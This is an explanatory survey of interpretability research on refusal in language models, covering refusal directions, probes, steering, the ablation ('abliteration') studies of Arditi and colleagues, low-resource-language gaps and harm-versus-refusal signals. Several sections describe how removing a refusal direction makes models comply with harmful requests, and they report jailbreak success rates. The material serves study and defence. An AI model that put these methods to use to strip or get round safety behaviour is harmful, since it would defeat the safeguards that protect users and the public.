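# Internal refusal signals in language models and how far they can be trusted to control behaviour

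## How models refuse, and what it takes to find a signal behind it

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what was asked. Chat assistants refuse requests for help with violence, fraud or harassment, mostly using stock phrases to apologise, say they cannot help and sometimes give a reason. Since about 2023, researchers have looked inside chat models for the variable that represents this decision. They want to know whether reading it could help spot dangerous requests, and whether changing it reliably changes what the model does.

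### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large part of the web. At that stage it seldom declines requests as an assistant would. Developers then post-train it, usually with some mix of the methods listed in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to maximise a reward based on people's preferences between replies. Direct preference optimisation uses such preferences without a separate reward model. If the examples and preferred replies decline requests that break the developer's policy, the model learns to decline them too.

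The line a model learns between answering and refusing does not match the policy exactly. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, often because the request sounds harmful. XSTest, a common test for this, mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. A jailbreak is an input written to exploit the opposite error and make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where the model lacks the ability, such as a request to transcribe audio, or where the request is too vague to answer.

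Much of what safety training changes may be limited to a few words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compared, token by token, the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its pre-trained base assigned to the safety-trained model's replies to harmful questions. It followed earlier work in which alignment operated mainly on a small subset of tokens. Refusals are usually recognizable from their opening words, so a natural place to look for the decision is just before the reply begins.

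### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps, for each token of the text, a list of numbers called an activation, usually thousands of them, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the rule for layer ℓ essentially as

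h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h is the activation at one token. At any depth, then, the activation equals the token's starting value plus everything that the layers have written so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can add something to it, take something away or swap a part, and let the remaining layers carry on from there.

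Every activation belongs to one layer and one token position, so a researcher has to choose both. The choice of position depends largely on the chat template. Before a chat model processes a request, software puts a marker before it to open the user's turn, then adds a marker after it to close the turn and a header showing that the assistant comes next. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls everything after the request the post-instruction tokens and searches for a refusal signal there. These tokens are the same for every request, but attention can carry information from the request into them, and the model has not yet begun its reply. Joad and colleagues likewise treat the token just before the reply as the model's decision state. The header seems to keep some of this role when it appears elsewhere. *Any-Depth Alignment*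 (2025) inserted it partway through a reply and found the model's assessment of harm concentrated there rather than in the words the model had generated.

### Concepts as directions, and the tools for testing them

A direction is a vector in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents more of a concept by moving the activation further along one fixed direction, whatever else the activation holds. If r is such a direction, scaled to length one, and h is an activation, the dot product r·h measures how strongly the concept is present in h. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Their counterexamples include concepts that models spread over curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces.

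The simplest way to find the direction for a concept in a model's activations is difference-in-means. The researcher runs one set of prompts that evoke the concept and another set that do not, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. For refusal, the two sets are typically harmful and harmless requests. These can also differ in subject matter, tone and perceived harm, so refusal may be only part of what the resulting direction captures.

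A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. It compares a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation with a threshold, and it doesn't change the model. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where the size and sign of α set how far and which way the activation moves. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along a unit vector r, h′ = h − (r·h)r, and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged.

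To use patching, a researcher might run a model on a harmful request and a harmless one, then copy an activation from the harmful run into the harmless run. If the model then refuses the harmless request, the copied activation was enough to cause the refusal. Copying activations from one layer or position at a time shows which ones carry the effect.

A researcher can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming a concept in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The sum never matches the activation exactly. For one SAE with 16,384 features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21, so roughly a fifth of the activation, by squared length, fell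 into the reconstruction residual, the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. Any analysis in terms of features misses whatever the model computes with that part.

### Readable, causal handle, complete bottleneck

Claims about a refusal signal come in three strengths. The weakest is that the signal is readable, which means a probe can predict from the activation whether the model is about to refuse. A stronger claim is that the signal is a causal handle, an internal variable that affects the behaviour when changed. The strongest is that it is a complete bottleneck, a variable that every route to the behaviour passes through, so setting its value determines the behaviour.

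The plumbing in a house shows how something can be readable without being a handle, and a handle without being a bottleneck. The dial on the water meter turns whenever water flows, so anyone can read the flow from it, but turning the dial by hand doesn't make water flow. The kitchen tap is a handle, because opening and closing it changes the flow. It is not a bottleneck, because someone upstairs can still run the shower when the tap is closed. Only the stopcock, where the pipe enters the house, shuts off all the water. Someone who had tested the plumbing only from the kitchen could easily mistake the tap for the stopcock.

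The features a probe relies on are not always the ones that drive a model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues studied truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model, using a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed features while the model answered. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's own output. When the researchers drew up the lists on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so the size of the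 gap is less certain than its existence.

A handle can also be hard for a probe to read. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching certain middle-layer tokens changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from some tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. The three standards therefore rank findings by how much control they give, regardless of how easily a probe can read them. Probes are also poor guides to which layer is best for intervening. In Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a signal that was readable from the first layer through layer 15, while intervening along it had the largest effect at layer 5.

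Steering, ablation and patching can establish that a variable is a handle on behaviour. Arditi and colleagues met this standard when they reported that a single direction could switch refusal off and on in 13 chat models, and they called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. To show that a variable is a bottleneck, the researcher also has to hold it fixed while varying everything else, including the wording, the format of the reply and the presence of a jailbreak. A single case in which the behaviour still changes refutes the claim, while a long run of successes only makes it more plausible, because an untested prompt may change the behaviour by another route.

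There are general reasons to expect such routes. Barez and colleagues note that models often compute the same thing along several redundant pathways, and that the circuits (sets of connected components) researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They warn that a direction that steers refusal may not fully capture how the model represents it. Redundancy also makes negative results ambiguous, because if ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may not use that information or may have a second copy elsewhere.

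### Counting refusals

All these tests require a person or program to decide which replies are refusals. The cheapest way is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored about 215,000 replies with a list of 30 phrases, at no cost and with perfectly repeatable results. Phrase matching fails when a model apologises and then complies, or when it declines in unusual words. It also scores gibberish as compliance, so steering that is strong enough to garble a model's text can appear to have removed its refusals. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored every reply twice, once with a phrase list and once for harmful content with Llama Guard 2, a classifier model from Meta.

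A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful, for example when the model wanders off the subject, so scores for refusal and harm can diverge. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tested models that take spoken input, labelled such deflections separately. Of the 54 disagreements in 360 comparisons between a judge model and human annotators, 52 involved deflection and only 2 were between refusal and harmful compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) similarly separates explicit from implicit non-compliance.

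Measuring over-refusal requires a scorer that detects refusals, whereas a safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3 detects harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching for fine-tuned versions of Gemma, but a higher rate for the base model (3.2% against 0.4%), which had never learned the stock phrases. Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that can label refusals directly, and checked it on replies to the 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 replies where the human annotators agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time, against 90.0% for phrase matching. Over all 450, it matched the annotators' majority vote 89.5% of the time. The disputed replies included requests for more detail and disclaimers followed by partial help, and it is not obvious that such replies have a correct label.

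The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Classifiers tend to inflate this rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but only 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose chat models, instructed to act as judges, caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Gao suggests multiplying a classifier's reported rate by its precision (here 83.5%), which would turn a reported 50% into about 42%. Smaller checks also found over-counting. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five errors made the attacks look more successful. Of 500 replies in *SARSteer*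 (2025), a judge model wrongly labelled 43 as unsafe, and all 43 were refusals followed by harmless text on the same topic.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative finding, that automatic judges did little better than chance across different attacks, models and topics. Its 6,642 human labels cover only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and people found 1,437 of them harmful. Poor accuracy on these hard cases is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary replies, most of which are plain refusals that any scorer gets right. But it is highly relevant to attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep whichever one the judge marks as harmful.

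Human labels depend on what the annotators count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful; a stricter threshold for harm would have lowered every rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the defences in place also matter. A gap of a few points between two papers that used different scorers therefore means very little. A change from nearly always refusing to hardly ever refusing is much harder to attribute to the scorer, provided that the replies are still coherent.

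### Why the evidence comes from open-weight models

Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to read or change its activations. Commercial services for closed models generally return text and don't expose the residual stream. Almost everything known about refusal signals therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download, mainly the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues examined had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and they caution that their findings may not extend to larger or proprietary models. Research is also limited by which tools are available for each model. Joad and colleagues found no public SAE for the version of Qwen they were studying, so they had to limit their SAE analysis to Gemma and Llama.

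Closed models are hard to study even with tests that need only text. Schwinn and colleagues left them out because companies update them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce, and because harmful requests often got accounts suspended. People with inside access can do more. Barez and colleagues describe a method for decoding activations that worked best between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, though that work did not concern refusal. Ulurmak and Kurban record each finding about internals with the model versions and interventions used, and treat general accounts of what safety training does inside a model as hypotheses still open to testing.

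## The single refusal direction

The claim that refusal depends on one direction dates from an April 2024 online post by Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their collaborators, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They had first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular attention heads and neurons that produce a refusal. Patching gave them a rough outline of one but little insight, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate feature, which then makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusals and injecting it should cause them. The injection result was less surprising, because in 2023 another team had added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B and the model refused 8 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. A second team had changed models' multiple-choice answers by steering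 along a refusal direction, but could not stop the models refusing in free-form replies.

Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 chat models in the full paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2024. The models were four sizes of Qwen (1.8 to 72 billion parameters), two of Yi, two of Gemma, three of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3.

### Finding the direction

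Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from public safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 of each to compute directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. For every layer ℓ and every post-instruction token i, they calculated

d(i,ℓ) = mean of h(i,ℓ) over harmful prompts − mean of h(i,ℓ) over harmless prompts

where h(i,ℓ) is the residual-stream activation at that token and layer. Dividing d by its own length gives a unit vector r, which points the same way.

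This produces a lot of candidates. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so it has 160. The researchers ranked them by their effect on the model. To avoid generating and scoring a full reply for each one, they looked only at the first token of the reply. If P is the total probability of the tokens with which a given model usually opens a refusal, such as "I", then

refusal log-odds = log P − log(1 − P)

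is positive when a refusal is the likelier opening. They chose the vector whose ablation lowered this number most on the harmful validation prompts. The vector also had to induce refusal when they added it on the harmless validation prompts, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts almost unchanged. They ruled out the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might work simply by suppressing the words "I cannot". The winning vectors came from layers between about a quarter and just over three-quarters of the way through the models.

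The researchers then tested the chosen vector in two ways. They raised the signal by adding d to the activation (h′ = h + d) at every token, but only in the layer that d came from. They removed the signal by directional ablation (h′ = h − (r·h)r) at every token and in every layer. Addition needs only one layer because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Ablation covers every layer because later layers can write the removed component back into the stream.

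### A worked example

Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 5, 1) and (7, 5, 3), and two harmless prompts produce (2, 2, 4) and (4, 0, 0). The averages are (6, 5, 2) and (3, 1, 2), so

d = (6, 5, 2) − (3, 1, 2) = (3, 4, 0)

The length of d is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number varies a good deal from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both sets, so the third entry of r is 0.

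Now a new harmful request arrives with the activation h = (8, 4, 1). Its strength along the direction is

r·h = 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 8

which is close to the harmful average of 7.6 and far from the harmless average of 2.6. Ablation subtracts 8 times r:

h′ = (8, 4, 1) − (4.8, 6.4, 0) = (3.2, −2.4, 1)

The strength is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The first two numbers have both changed because r has nonzero entries in both positions. Anything the model stores at right angles to r is unchanged, including the third number.

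A harmless request with the activation (1, 3, 4) has a strength of 3. Adding d gives (4, 7, 4), with a strength of 8, the same as the harmful request had before ablation. If refusal in later layers depends on this strength, the model should now answer the harmful request and refuse the harmless one.

### What happened in the 13 models

Real models behaved much like the example. The researchers first ablated the direction while each model replied to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of harm such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Refusals fell steeply in all 13 models and unsafe replies rose. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%.

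The experimenters then added the direction while the models replied to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse them. In one example from the April post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that this would be unethical. Asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification was harmful and addictive. The experimenters had caused these refusals and the model produced reasons to fit them, so the reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence of why it refused.

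Arditi and colleagues wrote the ablation permanently into the models' weights, then ran standard tests to see what else had changed. Most models scored about as well as before on exam questions (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K). But accuracy fell in every model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The drop was between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. The researchers point out that TruthfulQA's categories include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. So the direction probably isn't exclusive to refusing. The loss is small compared with the change in refusals, though, and the other scores don't suggest general damage.

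The April post also raised the possibility that the finding might not hold for later models trained differently. So far, results vary by model family. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models. After refusal directions were removed, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than its predecessor's to 37 points higher.

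### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their experiments support narrower claims. Strictly, "sufficient" would mean that a strong enough signal makes the model refuse whatever else the prompt contains, and "necessary" would mean that the model never refuses without the signal.

The researchers showed that adding d is sufficient to make models refuse ordinary requests. But d contains every average difference between the harmful and the harmless prompts. In most of these models, the harmful prompts were also the ones that led to refusals, so the subtraction cannot separate "this is harmful" from "I am going to refuse". The April post makes no claim about what the direction represents, and allows that it could be harm, danger or something with no name. The researchers also plotted activations along the axes of greatest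 variation and found that the first axis alone separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is good evidence that the contrast between the two sets is nearly one-dimensional in those layers. It is weaker evidence about refusal, which can have other causes.

Evidence from base models makes the harm reading more plausible. Arditi and colleagues took the directions they had found in chat models, measured them in the corresponding base models, and found that harmful and harmless prompts already differed along them. Chat training may therefore have attached refusal to a distinction that the model had learned from web text.

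Arditi and colleagues searched up to several hundred candidate vectors per model and chose the one that best suppressed refusal, so its success at suppressing refusal is not very surprising. They also tested it on fresh requests, which rules out the worry that it worked only on the 32 harmful prompts used for selection. But the search does not support the idea that the difference between harmful and harmless activations is, in general, the refusal signal, because most of the other candidates were also such differences and suppressed refusal less well. They say that their method relies on heuristics and is unlikely to be the best one, and they present the result as an existence proof.

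A more concrete problem for the claim that refusal requires this direction is that some models still refuse many harmful requests after it is removed. Many chat models come with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Llama 2's default system prompt includes long instructions to avoid harmful and unethical answers. Without a system prompt, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. With the default system prompt, the rate fell to 22.6%. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, the rate with the system prompt was below 10%. The Qwen models' system prompts gave no such protection.

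Llama 2 can still withhold harmful answers after ablation removes the direction thought to be necessary for refusal. A likely explanation is that the model has a second reason to decline. Without a system prompt, it declines because training taught it to react to harm in a certain way. With one, it can also decline because the prompt tells it to. Ablation removes the first reason but leaves the model able to follow instructions. Alternatively, a direction computed with the system prompt in place might have worked better, in which case the model has one mechanism whose direction shifts with the context. Either way, manipulating the vector that Arditi and colleagues found strongly affects refusal in all 13 models, but refusal does not depend on it entirely, at least in Llama 2. Other researchers have since argued that refusal takes up several dimensions even without a system prompt.

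### The same direction in other languages

The original study used English prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated them into 13 other languages, including German, Polish, Korean and Yoruba, and repeated the extraction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They tested the models on 572 harmful requests in each language. Ablating the English direction made the models comply with far more of these requests in the other languages too, including those written in different scripts.

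That alone might mean only that models handle safety in English internally. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ablated each one across all the languages. Compliance approached or passed 90% in every language in which the model had previously refused reliably. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, so it makes little difference which one an experimenter removes.

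Although the direction is widely shared across languages, models are easier to jailbreak in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is 1 for two tight, distant clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. Harmful prompts that the model did not refuse lay between the clusters. But the score is at best a rough guide to how easily a model can be jailbroken in a given language. Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

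Yoruba was also an exception when the English direction was added to Gemma-2-9B. Compliance fell to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only language in the set with very few resources for training models, so the weaker effect could be peculiar to Yoruba or the first sign of a wider limit.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a wider limit when she repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The results in Belarusian were much like those in English. Ablating the English direction raised Belarusian compliance to 99%, and the Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English requests as the English one.

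The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, and the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%. They were no better on their own languages. Because compliance in those was already so high, Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room an ablation had used up,

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A perfect ablation scores 1. The Tajik direction scored 0 on Tajik, and the Bashkir direction scored −1.30 on Bashkir, so ablating it made the model somewhat less compliant. These results are unsurprising, because subtracting averages can recover a refusal signal only if the model tends to refuse one of the two sets, and it hardly refuses anything in Bashkir or Tajik.

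Yet adding the English refusal direction can still make the model refuse in these languages. When Ivanova added it, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The mechanism that turns the signal into a refusal therefore seems to be present and to work at perhaps half strength, but harmful requests in these languages don't trigger it.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reached a similar diagnosis from measurements in 18 languages and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When harmful requests were simply translated, Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of them in languages such as Spanish and Chinese, and with more than 70% in the lower-resource half of the languages. For languages in the middle, such as Turkish and Hindi, probes could still tell harmful activations from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.85 or more. (The AUC is the chance that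 a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) But the activations' component along the English refusal direction was too small to trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the failure comes at an earlier step, since even the probes performed close to chance in the later layers. A shared refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee equal protection across languages, because the model must also recognise the harm in each language and represent it strongly enough along that direction.

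### Models without attention

All 13 of the original models were transformers. Recurrent and state-space models keep a running summary of the text, which they update with each new token, instead of using attention. If refusal depended on some property specific to attention, the direction should be absent from these models.

The first attempt to find out went badly. When Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, ablated the direction in a recurrent model from the RWKV v5 family, it printed strings of digits and symbols. They traced the problem to an assumption in the ablation formula, which sets the strength of the signal to zero as though zero meant "no refusal". The worked example above shows why it need not. There the harmless prompts had an average strength of 2.6, so an ablated activation ends up well below the level of an ordinary harmless prompt.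 Llama models tolerate this, but the RWKV model did not. The remedy is to move the activation to the harmless average:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + (r·ν)r + αd

where ν is the average harmless activation and α is a setting that the experimenter chooses. At α = 0 the strength equals the harmless average, and at α = 1 it equals the harmful average. In the example, α = 0 turns (8, 4, 1) into (4.76, −0.32, 1), with a strength of 2.6 instead of 0.

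With this correction, the RWKV model wrote coherent text and complied with a harmful request. The formula should also give more uniform control than plain addition. When d is added, the result still depends on where the prompt started, so the same setting may produce a refusal for a harmful request but not for a harmless one. The formula sets the strength directly, which should give the same result for both. Marshall and colleagues tried it on ten models, up to Llama 3 70B, and found that control was more uniform than with addition, but not perfect. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts behaved almost identically only when the researchers set the strength beyond the two averages, at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, so something other than this strength was still influencing the outcome.

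*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also tested whether different architectures share a refusal direction. The researchers ran a transformer and a second model on the same prompts and fitted the rotation that best aligned their activations. They used this rotation to map the transformer's refusal direction into the second model, then ablated it there. Because a rotation cannot stretch the space, the mapping has little freedom to create a refusal direction that the second model lacks. As a control, they put a random direction through the same steps. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source of the direction.

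| Model and place of ablation | No ablation | Refusal direction from Llama | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (state-space) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid), state-space part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid), attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Falcon-Mamba gives the clearest result. Removing a random direction had no effect, while removing the direction from Llama did about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own, which raised harmful answers to 41.5%. This is still a weaker effect than in the original 13 models. RWKV-6 is harder to interpret because removing a random direction was enough to get harmful answers to almost a third of the requests, so a good part of the 54.7% may come from general disruption. Together with the gibberish from RWKV v5, this suggests that models of this family are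 fragile under ablation. Testing only the attention part of the hybrid would have suggested that the direction hardly mattered, which shows the need to check more than one place.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also conflicts with Arditi and colleagues, who computed the direction from the residual stream. It reports that amplifying directions computed there tended to garble the text, whereas amplifying directions computed from a layer's output, before it joins the stream, produced refusals. The difference came from where the direction was computed, not where it was added. In Mistral-7B, under a jailbreak that otherwise succeeded 98% of the time, a direction computed from a layer's output cut attack success to 15% when added to that output and 23% when added to the residual stream, a gap within the margin of error. A direction of the same strength computed from the residual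 stream cut it only to 48%.

Steering strength may explain part of the conflict. Residual-stream directions did work in this study within a narrow range of lower strengths. Arditi and colleagues added exactly the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, which keeps activations near values the model produces on its own.

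## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so researchers cannot use the usual subtraction to distinguish a representation of harm from a decision to refuse. To do that, they need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two token positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The first is the last token of the user's request. The second is the last post-instruction token, which comes just before the reply and is among the positions where Arditi and colleagues searched for the refusal direction. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request, but the second also comes after the template's closing markers.

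### Two positions, two groupings

Those markers carry no information about the request, yet they affect refusal. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with the full template, but only 58.9% without the post-instruction tokens. Qwen2 fell from 98.0% to 81.3% and Llama 2 from 100% to 85.3%. If refusal were already determined by the end of the request, removing the tokens after it should have made little difference. However, chat training always includes the template, so unfamiliar formatting could explain some of the drop.

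Zhao and colleagues then looked at how activations group at each position. For every layer they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones. They scored any other activation h by

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive score means that h lies closer to the refused harmful requests. The two averages differ in both harm and refusal, so ordinary requests can't show which of the two the score follows. The mismatched cases can. If a harmful request that the model answered scores above zero, the grouping follows harm, and if it scores below zero, the grouping follows refusal.

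At the last token of the request, requests grouped by whether they were harmful in all three models. Harmful requests that the models had answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless ones that they had refused mostly scored below. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy, but at this position such requests grouped with the harmless ones. At the last post-instruction token, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model had refused them. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

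A grouping like this can arise because harmful and harmless prompts end differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs and computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation in the harmfulness reading. Of the harmful prompts, 84% ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction may have recorded little more than how the prompts ended. Among prompts with the same final token, readings from models with different pretraining runs on the same data still had a correlation of 0.74 in most cases, which suggests a shared signal but doesn't establish that it concerns harm. The models are much smaller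 than those of Zhao and colleagues, but the same risk exists wherever harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections.

### Making the two signals disagree

Steering gives better evidence than grouping, but the most obvious steering experiment is also inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction in the same way at the last post-instruction token. Adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions are quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Since both lead to refusal, though, the harmfulness direction might simply be a second way to make the model refuse, unrelated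 to how it judges the request.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion test. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, which made the agreeable word the correct answer for harmful requests. A signal that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only represents declining should push it towards "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2; those for Llama 3 were similar.

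| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Add refusal direction | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | "No" | Subtract refusal direction | Tends to shift to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
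| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

This is stronger evidence than clustering for two reasons. First, the researchers changed the signals and observed how the answers changed, so the result is causal, whereas clustering shows only that information can be read from the signals. Second, the two explanations predict opposite answers. If the harmfulness direction were just another refusal direction, adding it would have kept the answer at "No". There is also no obvious reason why a direction that recorded only how prompts end would make the model call a harmless request harmful.

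The comparison is not perfectly even, though, because the two directions were also applied to different tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token of the input because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. They also had to choose the wording of the question for each model, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

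A later replication in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgments and, initially, 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a stricter test on Llama, which matched the size of the added vector and included random directions for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed no judgments and moved the replies towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness signal is therefore stronger in Qwen models than in Llama models.

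The harmfulness direction can have more effect on refusal than the refusal direction does. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which concerns attacks on the start of the reply, adding the harmfulness direction restored some refusals, while adding a separate refuse-or-comply direction restored almost none.

Refusals look much alike inside the model whatever prompted them, but the harmfulness signal seems to vary more with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions for separate categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. In the reply-inversion test on harmful requests from this category, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction raised the share of "No" answers to 100%. Subtracting the direction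 for political campaigning raised it to only 32%, and subtracting an average over all categories raised it to 52%. A single harmfulness direction therefore blends several kinds of harm.

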